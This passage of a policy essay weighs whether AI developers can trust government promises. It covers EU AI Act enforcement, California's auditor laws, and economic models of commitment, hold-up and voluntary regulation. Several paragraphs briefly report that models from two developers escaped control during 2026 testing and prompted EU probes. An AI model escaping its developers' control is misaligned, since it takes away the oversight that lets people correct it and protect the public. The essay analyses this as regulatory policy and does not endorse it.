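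At least one observer, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described the AI Office's approach in the year before August as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He has an interest in keeping his clients on good terms with the regulator, but no obvious reason to flatter it in a professional journal. He says the office now expects companies to have used the year to prepare.

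A harder test began in October, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models they had lost control of during tests that summer. Both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves. In December, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources were discussing confidential information, which is awkward for a regulator that promises discretion. However, the leak concerned the Commission's plans, and the article does not identify which side the sources were on.

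If the Commission fines either company, it will have to show for the first time how it takes code commitments into account. A fine would not break any promise, since the cooperative year had ended and Article 78 never ruled out fines. But other developers will notice if the two companies get no credit for signing and disclosing.

Campaigners worry about the opposite outcome. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, called for full enforcement of the Act and the code, including fines and removal from the market. Its signatories, who included members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations about themselves. In their view, the Commission owes the public a way to check those declarations, and that depends on the AI Office's staff and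 skills.

The Commission was still working out its procedures and guidance after enforcement had begun. In October 2026 it drafted procedural rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. A company under investigation could see the evidence only through outside advisers, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. The same month the Commission published a report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), on how to interpret the code's rules about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report's checklist should help providers, but it was published after they had to sign the code and after enforcement of the code had begun.

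### The deadlines that moved

The Act's other deadlines were less dependable. Its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027 and gave high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, an extra year, until 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. It did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models, so the code's signatories kept the timetable they had planned for.

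There is little public evidence on what the delay cost companies that had prepared for the old dates. Those that had already hired compliance staff and tested their systems had likely spent money that slower rivals could now put off spending, perhaps for 16 months. But they also had a head start, and customers may value a system that already meets the coming rules. The effect on future preparation seems clearer, since a company that expects the EU to postpone its deadlines has a reason to prepare late. If enough companies do so, their unreadiness becomes an argument for postponing.

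The state was not ready either. Article 27 of the Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, and it requires the AI Office to supply a template. Uuk reported in late November 2026 that the Commission was still asking for comments on a draft. Under the original deadline, these users would have had to produce assessments from August without the template. The delay treated them better than keeping the deadline would have, because it made up for the government's own lateness.

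The Omnibus also added a duty at short notice by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. When the ban began, the Commission's guidelines on applying it were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maker of a general image generator, which a determined user might trick, has more reason to ask what precautions are enough than the maker of an app designed to undress people in photographs, which clearly has to stop.

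### California's verifiers and auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk and calls these auditors independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

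According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early version of the bill, from March 2025, would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified the model. This full safe harbour would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer, but it would also have left injured people to bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes.

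The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces, drops the immunity and leaves only a rule of evidence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but concedes that the meaning is unclear. The provision does not limit relevance to evidence that helps the defendant. An audit report under AB 1405 must describe deficiencies and whether the company followed its own safety standards, so a plaintiff could use a report that found a problem the company never fixed.

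SB 813 gives developers a few other benefits. The law creates no liability merely for failing to meet one of its standards. The responsible agency must reduce duplication where practicable, for example by accepting audits done for similar purposes, and must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, which gives developers a say in the standards. But the state must publish a notice that its criteria do not amount to an endorsement of any AI system, so a developer cannot advertise its model as state-approved.

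Auditors do better. The state vouches for the expertise of an auditor it designates, which presumably helps the auditor attract clients. The auditor may charge market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result, and it may redact trade secrets from its annual report. The agency must also publish its criteria and set procedures for suspension, so an auditor can know in advance how it could lose the credential. AB 1405 protects registered auditors' market by barring anyone else from selling these audits from 1 January 2029. In exchange, according to Mondaq, auditors must keep their records for ten years, avoid conflicts of interest and not review their own earlier work.

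The state then changed the timetable and possibly the terms of the bargain. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that moved the deadline for the verifiers' criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. The order also moved up work on the registry of auditors, to December 2027 according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Auditors waiting to apply might welcome these changes, which tightened the government's own deadlines.

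On 18 November, ten weeks after the signing, the governor released recommendations that the state require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). If the legislature agrees, it will have to change the clause that makes audits voluntary. Developers who saw SB 813 as a settlement might feel misled, but the law contained no promise to keep audits voluntary. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws because it feared a separate Californian regime. OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), so some developers may not object to compulsory testing.

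### Is the statute worth the wait?

A statute makes it harder for the government to change its commitments quietly. CAISI could renegotiate its testing agreements when the commerce secretary's priorities changed, but the Commission cannot drop Article 78 just because a new commissioner dislikes it, and California cannot compel audits without a vote. The Omnibus shows that legislatures do change laws, but they do it in public, and companies can lobby against a change while it is still a bill.

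That protection covers only what is written in the Act. The promises of a lighter burden and a cooperative year were not in it, though they probably mattered a good deal to companies deciding whether to sign in July 2025. The Commission seems to have kept its promise of a cooperative year, but it had little to lose by doing so. This is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a promise that was harder to keep.

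Statutes are also slow. The EU experts spent a year writing the code, and another year passed before the Commission could enforce the duties behind it. California's legislature was considering SB 813 in March 2025, and the state's criteria for verifiers are due more than two years later. US agencies needed only about two months for their testing framework, but they haven't published it, whereas a developer can read the EU's code to learn what the regulator expects.

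The EU regains some flexibility by setting broad duties in the Act and leaving the detail to the code, which the AI Office reviews at least every two years without going back to the legislature. Signatories receive any new version and choose whether to sign it, and they may withdraw at any time, so they are not bound by commitments they never accepted. But two years is a long time in AI, and revising the code cannot fix a gap in the Act.

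The incidents of summer 2026 may have exposed such a gap. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers models on the market and not those still in testing, and the escapes began during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported a Commission official's answer that the rules do not apply during tests, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Under a negotiated agreement, the two sides could have added a paragraph on escapes within weeks. Under the Act, the Commission has to interpret the existing text broadly or wait for an amendment, and a company that relied on the narrower reading may feel that the terms have changed after the fact. The company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it under Article 101.

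## Why might a company doubt a government's promise?

A company may doubt a government's promise even if it believes the officials who made it are honest. Once the company has cooperated, officials may have good reasons to act differently, and the company may have little left to bargain with. If the company performs well, officials may ask for more. They may also leave office, or find that another agency has different plans. Economists have studied these problems in other industries. In two small models, a company with a lot to lose may need to be 80% sure of a promise before acting on it, and an official with an even chance of leaving office may gain by breaking a promise. Better institutions help, though evidence from England after 1688 suggests that trust can take decades to follow.

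### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if the government will have a reason to abandon it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built houses there. To discourage building, the government announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But once there are houses on the plain, the best policy is to protect them. People foresee this and build anyway, and the government ends up paying for the dams and levees.

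A two-period calculation shows where the problem comes from. Let S be society's welfare, which the government wants to make as large as possible. Firms and households act in each period (x₁ and x₂), and the government sets a policy in each (π₁ and π₂). What people do in period 1 depends partly on the policy they expect in period 2. X₁ and X₂ are the rules that link people's actions to policy. A government that waits until period 2 to choose π₂ takes x₁ as fixed, so it picks the policy at which a small change would bring no further gain:

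(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could bind itself in period 1 would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

This term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do in period 1 (x₁), multiplied by the value of that effect to society. In period 2 the government can no longer influence x₁, so it ignores the term. Its choice is the best available at that point, but society ends up worse off than under the plan made in advance.

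In an AI safety partnership, a developer might decide how much to disclose before officials decide how to use the information. A promise of leniency is useful at first because it encourages disclosure. Once officials have the information, they keep it even if they break the promise, and punishing the company may protect the public or please voters. A developer that expects this will disclose less.

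Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymakers in their examples are not "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem doesn't require a conflict of interest either, since it arises even in a society of identical households.

Governments do not always give in to the temptation to break a promise once a company has invested. After someone has invented a product, it would be efficient to let everybody copy it, but few people would seriously propose abolishing patents for that reason. Kydland and Prescott were less hopeful about oil, suspecting that companies were holding back on developing new sources because they expected price controls. Some people at the time wanted to tax away "excessive" oil profits. They correctly argued that this could not affect past investments, but it could still discourage future ones. Patents probably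 hold up better because they are backed by law and long practice, while a new agency's assurance to an AI developer has neither.

### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

Companies that invest abroad are familiar with the risk of hold-up, in which one party changes the terms once the other can no longer back out. Shotts (2015) describes political risk in general as a hold-up problem. The most obvious form is nationalisation. A less obvious form is "creeping expropriation", in which a government changes its tax law, intellectual property protection or regulations so that the business earns less. An AI developer is probably more exposed to creeping expropriation than to nationalisation.

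In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the economist Raymond Vernon described how a government may go back on its promises after a company has invested. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises his theory, now known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company invests, it can choose between countries, and the host government may be unable to extract the ore without it, so the government offers generous terms. The company cannot move the mine once it is dug. The company's profits may start to look excessive, and local firms may learn to do the same work. The government can then raise taxes or take over the mine.

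Chile nationalised the property of two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, obtained nearly full compensation. Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, received nothing. The difference suggests that a company can protect itself by making sure others would also suffer if the government broke its promise.

A developer that shows evaluators how to defeat a model's safeguards is in a similar position to the mining company, because it cannot take that knowledge back. Once officials have learned to test models on one developer's systems, they may also need less help from that developer, as the host country needed less help with its mine.

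However, the theory fits industries outside natural resources less well. According to Eden and colleagues, many case studies found that companies kept enough power to stop governments from exploiting them, especially in high-technology manufacturing, where the host country also wanted the company's next product. In Mexico, the government's position was strongest before foreign carmakers entered the market. The carmakers gained bargaining power once they had built strong relationships with local suppliers and customers.

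AI developers have some of the same protection. They release new models often, so a government that misuses what it learned from one may struggle to get early access to the next. This gives officials a reason to behave well, but it doesn't undo the harm to the developer if they misuse the information anyway.

### The ratchet effect

A company may also worry that if it cooperates too well, the government will set a stricter target. Firms then hold back to keep future targets low, which is known as the ratchet effect. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983; journal version 1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole studied this effect in a centrally planned economy.

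In one model, a planner sets a factory's rewards in two successive periods. Only the factory's managers know whether it is highly productive. The planner cannot commit in the first period to the terms of the second. If a productive factory produces as much as it should, the planner learns that it is productive and sets later terms that leave it with no surplus. If the factory instead produces as little as an unproductive one would, it gives up some profit now but faces easier terms later.

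The managers therefore compare A, the profit they lose now by concealing the factory's productivity, with δR. R is the profit they would make later if the planner were certain that the factory was unproductive, and the discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit next period. The managers are sure to reveal the truth only if A is at least δR. If A is 3, R is 5 and δ is 0.9, then δR is 4.5, so they will conceal the factory's productivity at least some of the time.

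The planner can respond by paying a larger first-period bonus, so that a firm loses more by concealing its ability. But the planner then pays more for honesty than it would in a one-off deal, and may prefer not to know the firm's ability at that price. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) reaches a more pessimistic result. In its model, no first-period scheme gets all firms to reveal their abilities fully, and many firms with different abilities perform alike.

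Freixas and colleagues thought the idea applied well beyond central planning, for example to an efficient utility whose regulator keeps cutting its prices, or to carmakers facing emission limits. German industry's unambitious energy-efficiency pledge of the 1990s might be another example, though ordinary hard bargaining could explain it just as well.

For example, an AI developer might find a way to block nearly all attempts to extract dangerous advice from its model, and report the result. Officials might then make that level the minimum for every future model. The public would gain if the developer could keep meeting that minimum cheaply. But a developer that expects a stricter target may report only that it matches its rivals, so officials would not learn what is possible. A developer has less reason to hide its result if it thinks its rivals would struggle more than it would to meet a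 strict standard, since the standard might win it customers.

### Turnover and divided authority

An official who makes a promise may be replaced before it has to be kept, and the successor may not feel bound by it. Freixas and colleagues give this as one reason why planners rarely commit themselves. The successor also has less to gain from honouring the promise, because the company has already handed over its information and the predecessor has already taken the credit for the agreement. If the company later causes an accident, the successor will get the blame. Developers had reason to consider this risk in 2026, when CAISI's leadership and priorities changed.

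Even an official who stays in post can promise only what is within the agency's power. If a testing agency promises not to punish a developer for what it finds, a consumer-protection regulator or a prosecutor may still do so. Similarly, the licensing clause in the June 2026 order did not stop the Commerce Department from restricting two of Anthropic's models.

The risk of a broken promise grows with the number of agencies involved. Suppose three agencies will see a developer's disclosure, and each is 90% likely to respect the promise. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three will respect it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves about a 27% chance that at least one will break it. If they all follow the same president's instructions, they are more likely to keep or break the promise together, and the chance that all three will respect it is between 73% and 90%.

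### When is it worth disclosing?

Whether a 73% chance is good enough depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose. Suppose that it has found a flaw and is deciding whether to tell the government. If officials keep their promise of confidentiality and leniency, it gains a benefit B, perhaps because they help to fix the flaw before criminals find it. If they break the promise, it suffers a loss L, such as a fine or a leak. If it keeps quiet, it gains and loses nothing. Let q be the probability that officials keep the promise. The expected value of disclosing is then

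qB − (1 − q)L

The developer should disclose if this expected value is at least zero, which means that q must be at least L/(B + L). If B is $2 million and L is $8 million, q must be at least 80%. At 73%, the developer would expect to lose about $700,000 by disclosing. It could therefore have good reason to say nothing even if it believes that the government will probably keep its word.

The government can lower the threshold without becoming more trustworthy. If it halves the loss to $4 million, for example by capping the fine, q only has to reach 0.67. Doubling the benefit to $4 million while the loss stays at $8 million has the same effect, because only the ratio of L to B matters. The developer can also reduce its own loss by describing a failed safeguard without revealing exactly how to defeat it, although this makes the disclosure less useful to officials.

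### When is it worth keeping faith?

The value of q depends on what officials gain by keeping or breaking their word. If they dealt with companies only once, they would often gain by breaking it. But they usually need the companies' cooperation again, so a repeated game is a better model than a one-time game.

Suppose that an official gets a payoff of C in each period of continuing cooperation. A breach brings a larger payoff, D, for one period, perhaps because the official wins a popular prosecution with evidence that a company volunteered. Companies then stop cooperating, and the official gets only N in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, keeping faith for ever is worth C/(1 − δ) and a breach is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping faith pays if

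δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

With C = 3, D = 5 and N = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. An official who values the next period at 95% of this one has a discount factor of 0.95, well above the threshold, and so keeps the promise. But if the official has a 50% chance of leaving office before each new period, and cares nothing for what happens after that, the discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which is below the threshold, and the official breaks the promise.

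| | Discount factor | Value of keeping faith | Value of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official certain to stay | 0.95 | 60.0 | 24.0 |
| Official with a 50% chance of leaving each period | 0.475 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The official's character and the payoffs in each period are the same in both rows. The margin in the second row is small, so an official who cared a little about reputation after leaving office might still keep the promise. A permanent civil servant, who expects to deal with the same companies for years, is a safer partner than a political appointee who may leave by the next election.

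In the model, companies notice a breach at once. If they take one period longer, the official gets D twice, and δ² must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.71. Slow detection is a serious problem for promises of confidentiality, because breaches of them are hard to see.

A promise is also less credible when the official has other partners to turn to. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives a medieval example. English kings had good reason to protect their lenders, but Edward I confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants could lend on a larger scale. In the model, a second source of funds raises N, the payoff after trust is lost. If N rises from 1 to 2.5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A government that can turn to several AI developers might likewise risk losing the trust of one, particularly if that developer's rivals are pleased to see it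 in trouble.

A government is also more tempted to break a promise in an emergency. A king at risk of losing a war had little reason to worry about whether he could borrow in ten years' time, and North and Weingast point to a long history of agreements broken under the strain of war. Similarly, a government that feared an imminent AI-enabled attack might care little whether developers would cooperate the following year.

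### What institutions can do

North and Weingast argue that England solved a problem of this kind after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had been unreliable borrowers. In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year ended, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, and he repeatedly made the lenders renew the loan, so they didn't get their money back until 1628.

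After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and many members of Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan and gained the right to audit government spending. Subscribers to a large loan in 1694 formed the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's approval.

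These changes altered several of the payoffs in the repeated game. Parliament had just removed one king, so his successors risked more by breaking a promise. It also granted them enough tax revenue to reduce what they could gain by doing so. Several parties now had to agree before a promise could be broken, so one short-sighted person could no longer make that decision alone. Lenders responded by supplying far more money, and government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

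It is doubtful that lenders trusted the new institutions as quickly as this suggests. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, which suggests that part of the eventual fall had little to do with Parliament. Nor did Britain borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. Sussman, in *Financial Developments in London*, also cites the historian Gregory Clark's finding that the revolution had no significant effect on the return to capital.

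The two accounts are partly compatible. North and Weingast make a strong case that the government could borrow much more after 1688, and the early loans at 14% suggest that lenders wanted to be paid for the risk. The government seems to have needed longer to build a record that made the risk look small. Similarly, even if an AI agency obtained excellent legal safeguards, developers might wait to see how it treated the first company to report something embarrassing.

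Telephone networks are a more recent and clear case of hold-up, since a company cannot dig up its cables and take them to another country. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telecoms regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and concluded that quite different systems could attract private investment if they included three restraints: limits on the regulator's discretion, limits on changing the system itself, and an institution, such as an independent court, that could enforce both. Chile relied on detailed legislation. Britain and Jamaica, where a parliamentary majority can easily change the law, relied more on the companies' operating licences, although how far a state can bind itself by contract is a separate legal question.

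The American testing order of June 2026 has none of the three restraints. The EU's AI Act has the last two but is weaker on the first, because the Commission can decide how much credit to give a company that followed the code.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone could tell when a policymaker broke them. They also suggested that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years, except perhaps in an emergency. Such a delay would stop officials from changing the rules to exploit what companies had just told them. But AI changes so quickly that two years may be too long to wait for a useful correction, and officials could start treating every correction as an emergency.

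### Where the models mislead

In the disclosure model, a company loses nothing by keeping quiet, which is unrealistic if the government is a major customer or controls something the company needs, such as an export licence. Suppose that refusing to disclose would cost the developer $2 million. The probability of the promise being kept that it needs in order to disclose then falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If refusing would cost $8 million, disclosing would leave it no worse off than refusing, even if officials were certain to break their promise. A high rate of participation may therefore reflect companies' dependence on the government rather than their trust in it. The threat of regulation can have a similar effect.

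Dependence can also protect the company. A government that relies on one developer for its cyber defences would hesitate to mistreat it, whatever the law allowed. But officials might also be reluctant to hold that developer to its side of the agreement. The simple models leave out this effect because they cover only one side's promise at a time.

The thresholds are also only rough guides, because no company knows q to the nearest 10%, and it may have little idea how much a leak would cost. Companies can also reveal a little and see what happens, so disclosure isn't really a yes-or-no choice. The models are more useful for showing which changes would help than for predicting what a particular company will do.

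A larger difficulty is that keeping a promise can be wrong. The payoffs in the repeated game are those of the official, whose interests may differ from the public's. If an agency promised not to use its test results to delay a release, and then discovered that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, most people would want it to break the promise. In the flood plain example, by contrast, the government changed its mind without learning anything new.

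Freixas and colleagues recognised that new information makes commitment difficult, because the planner would have to specify in advance how the terms would change with everything it might learn. A government can partly address this by naming its exceptions at the start, such as an imminent threat to life. Companies can then expect those exceptions and may keep cooperating after officials use one. But if the exceptions are broad, a company has to estimate how likely officials are to invoke them, which makes the promise less useful to it.

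Finally, a government can make itself credible to its partners in ways that hurt other people. *What we can learn from the early history of sovereign debt* (2015) uses seven centuries of European evidence to argue that states borrowed most easily when their creditors had privileged access to decisions and the taxpayers who repaid the debts had less influence. This arrangement made promises to lenders believable, but it may not always have made society better off. A government could likewise win AI developers' trust by giving them a veto over the rules, while leaving the people whom the developers' models might harm with no say in the bargain.

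## Does a voluntary scheme also need a believable threat of regulation?

A voluntary scheme usually needs a believable threat of regulation if it is supposed to make companies do something expensive. Companies will take cheap precautions to protect their reputation or keep customers, but few will pay much more than they expect a law to cost them. European carmakers missed a voluntary target on carbon dioxide while the threatened law was years away, and made faster progress once it had passed. A government can both threaten a law and promise restraint if it states in advance how it will respond to good or poor performance by companies. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had done this for frontier AI. Congress had a detailed bill that the president might veto, and the British government had not produced the frontier AI bill it announced in 2024.

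### How much a threat is worth

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a company that can either accept a voluntary duty or refuse it and risk a law. Let V be the cost of the voluntary duty, L the cost of complying with the law, and p the probability that the law will pass if the company refuses. If accepting keeps the law away, the company gains by accepting whenever

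V ≤ pL

Suppose a law would cost the company 100. If the law has a 60% chance of passing unless the company accepts a voluntary duty, the company has reason to accept a duty costing up to 60. If the chance is 10%, that limit falls to 10. A harsher law could make up for a weaker threat, since a 20% chance of a law costing 300 also has an expected cost of 60. But companies lobby harder against harsher laws, so those laws are probably less likely to pass.

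This is the most a company would accept, and officials may get less. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, noted that voluntary agreements can reduce compliance costs by giving companies more flexibility. Suppose the law would cut pollution by 100 units at a cost of 100, while a company free to choose its own methods could make each unit of reduction for 0.7. Officials who care only about pollution would accept any agreement that cuts it by more than they expect from waiting for the law. The two sides then have a range to bargain over:

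| Chance of a law | Least that officials would accept | Most that the company would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 units, costing the company 42 | 86 units, costing it 60 |
| 10% | 10 units, costing the company 7 | 14 units, costing it 10 |

The threat of regulation sets the range of agreements that government and industry would both accept, and their relative bargaining power determines where in that range they settle. Segerson and Miceli therefore concluded that voluntary agreements could leave the environment better or worse off.

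When a scheme covers several companies, some can benefit without contributing. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint target to avoid a tax, and found that a sub-group of firms would still have a reason to take part. Suppose the tax would cost each of ten firms 10, and meeting the target would cost 27 in total. Three firms could meet it for 9 each. If one of them left, the other two would have to pay 13.5 each, more than the tax, so the scheme would collapse and all ten would pay 10. None of the three gains by leaving, and the other seven avoid the tax without contributing. Developers that did not sign the White House Accord are in a similar position to those seven if the signatories' efforts delay a law.

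A company can also act before officials ask it to. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, found that such self-regulation benefits society if the regulator's only alternative is a law, but can do harm if the regulator would otherwise have negotiated an agreement. Once a company has made modest improvements, officials have less to gain from a law, so their threat to seek one is weaker when they negotiate.

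### When nobody can enforce the agreement

The simple model assumes that a company honors an agreement once it has signed. In *Non-binding voluntary agreements*, Glachant (2007) dropped that assumption and modeled a legislature influenced by lobbying. He concluded that governments should use such agreements selectively, depending on the industry and the lobbyists' influence.

A threat of regulation is weaker when the law would take years to arrive. Suppose a company signs a voluntary agreement, does nothing, and expects the legislature to take three years to respond. If the company values each year's costs at 90% of the previous year's, a 60% chance of a law costing 100 amounts to an expected cost of 60 × 0.9³, or about 44, instead of 60. The threat then gives the company a financial reason to carry out only duties that cost less than about 44. If legislators have also lost interest by then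 and the chance of a law has halved, that limit falls to about 22. The company may still sign a more demanding agreement, but it has no financial reason to carry it out.

Officials can also misbehave. *The Regulation Dilemma* (2004), by the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, describes enforcement as a game in which the company and the regulator would both do better by cooperating than by fighting, but each fears that the other will exploit its cooperation.

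| | Officials are flexible | Officials punish every breach |
|---|---|---|
| The company polices itself | Problems get fixed at low cost | The company pays for faults that it reported itself |
| The company evades the rules | The company saves money and the public bears the risk | Both sides spend heavily on inspections and lawsuits |

A threat of regulation makes evasion less attractive, but it does not reassure a company that worries about how officials will treat it if it reports its own faults. To reassure the company, officials have to set limits on that treatment. If a regulator offers only the threat, companies may sign up but disclose little about their faults.

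Governments often turn to voluntary schemes where their threats of regulation are weakest. A feature in Resources (2007), the magazine of an American environmental think tank, observed that most such programmes dealt with pollutants that were not yet regulated and for which legislative authority might be hard to obtain. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) noted that governments can use voluntary agreements when other instruments face strong political opposition. This makes the record of voluntary schemes hard to interpret, because a scheme may have achieved little where the industry was powerful enough to block a law. Even a modest agreement might then be better than the realistic alternative of no law.

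### Carmakers, factories and toxic chemicals

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about 25% less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009. The European association presented its commitment as a full substitute for new legislation, and the Commission warned that it would propose a law if the carmakers failed.

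Average emissions from new cars in the EU fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, roughly 70% of the promised reduction. The Commission had already announced in 2007 that it would legislate, and the EU adopted a regulation in April 2009. The regulation set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with fines for each gram above a manufacturer's target. By 2013 the average had fallen to about 127 grams, a drop of about 5 grams a year since 2008, compared with about 2.5 grams a year before.

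The regulation may not have caused all of the improvement. Several countries had introduced taxes that favoured efficient cars, and the financial crisis encouraged people to buy smaller ones. The figures also come from laboratory tests, and the gap between laboratory and road emissions widened considerably over the period. Still, the case fits the model. The Commission carried out its threat, but the first binding limits took effect 14 years after the agreement. At the discount rate used above, a law that is certain to cost a company 100 in 14 years has a present cost of only about 23.

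The Dutch government made a firmer promise of restraint. Under its 1999 benchmarking covenant, large energy users agreed to bring their plants into the most energy-efficient tenth of comparable plants worldwide by 2012. In return, the government promised not to impose extra national measures on their energy use or carbon dioxide emissions. Firms that did not join could expect stricter conditions in their environmental permits. The IPCC describes industrial energy agreements of this kind as essentially contracts, with targets, timetables and commitments from all parties.

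The EU's emissions trading scheme capped many of the same firms' emissions from 2005, but this did not break the promise, which covered only Dutch measures. Still, a company that had expected the covenant to settle its climate obligations now had more of them. The target also rose and fell with the performance of foreign competitors, so a plant already near the top might have had little to do. Böhringer, an economist who studied voluntary commitments, argued that monitoring alone does not make them effective and that governments also have to negotiate hard for demanding goals.

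American regulators usually relied on looser programmes. In *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, Mazurek counted 42 voluntary initiatives that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and industry groups had developed since 1988. One of the best known, the 33/50 programme, began in 1991. The EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and national releases reached the 50% goal a year early.

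Much of that fall might have happened anyway. The baseline was three years older than the programme, so the EPA's figures included cuts that companies had made before it existed. An international treaty was also phasing out two of the chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) compared participants with non-participants in the chemical industry, adjusting for differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't, and concluded that the programme had reduced releases between 1991 and 1993. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, studied a wider range of manufacturers, accounted for the cuts made before the programme, and found that it had not caused the decline between 1991 and 1995.

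In 1990 Congress ordered new limits on many of the same chemicals, so even a positive result would not show that companies act without a threat. Khanna and Damon found that firms facing higher costs from the coming limits were more likely to join the voluntary scheme.

The EPA had also pledged that participation was "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008), meaning that companies would get no special scrutiny for staying out and no relief for joining. Innes and Sam's results suggest that participants then faced fewer inspections. Inspectors may simply have been more interested in dirtier plants, but a company that stayed out could reasonably have asked whether the EPA had kept its word. A later programme, Performance Track, openly offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits.

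### Does a threat make companies less sincere?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) asked which companies carry out their commitments. They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

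One explanation is that managers who volunteer feel responsible for making the commitment work, while those who sign under pressure do the minimum. Another is that regulators threaten the companies they trust least, which would have performed worse anyway. Short and Toffel accounted for past compliance, but an observational study cannot completely rule out the second explanation.

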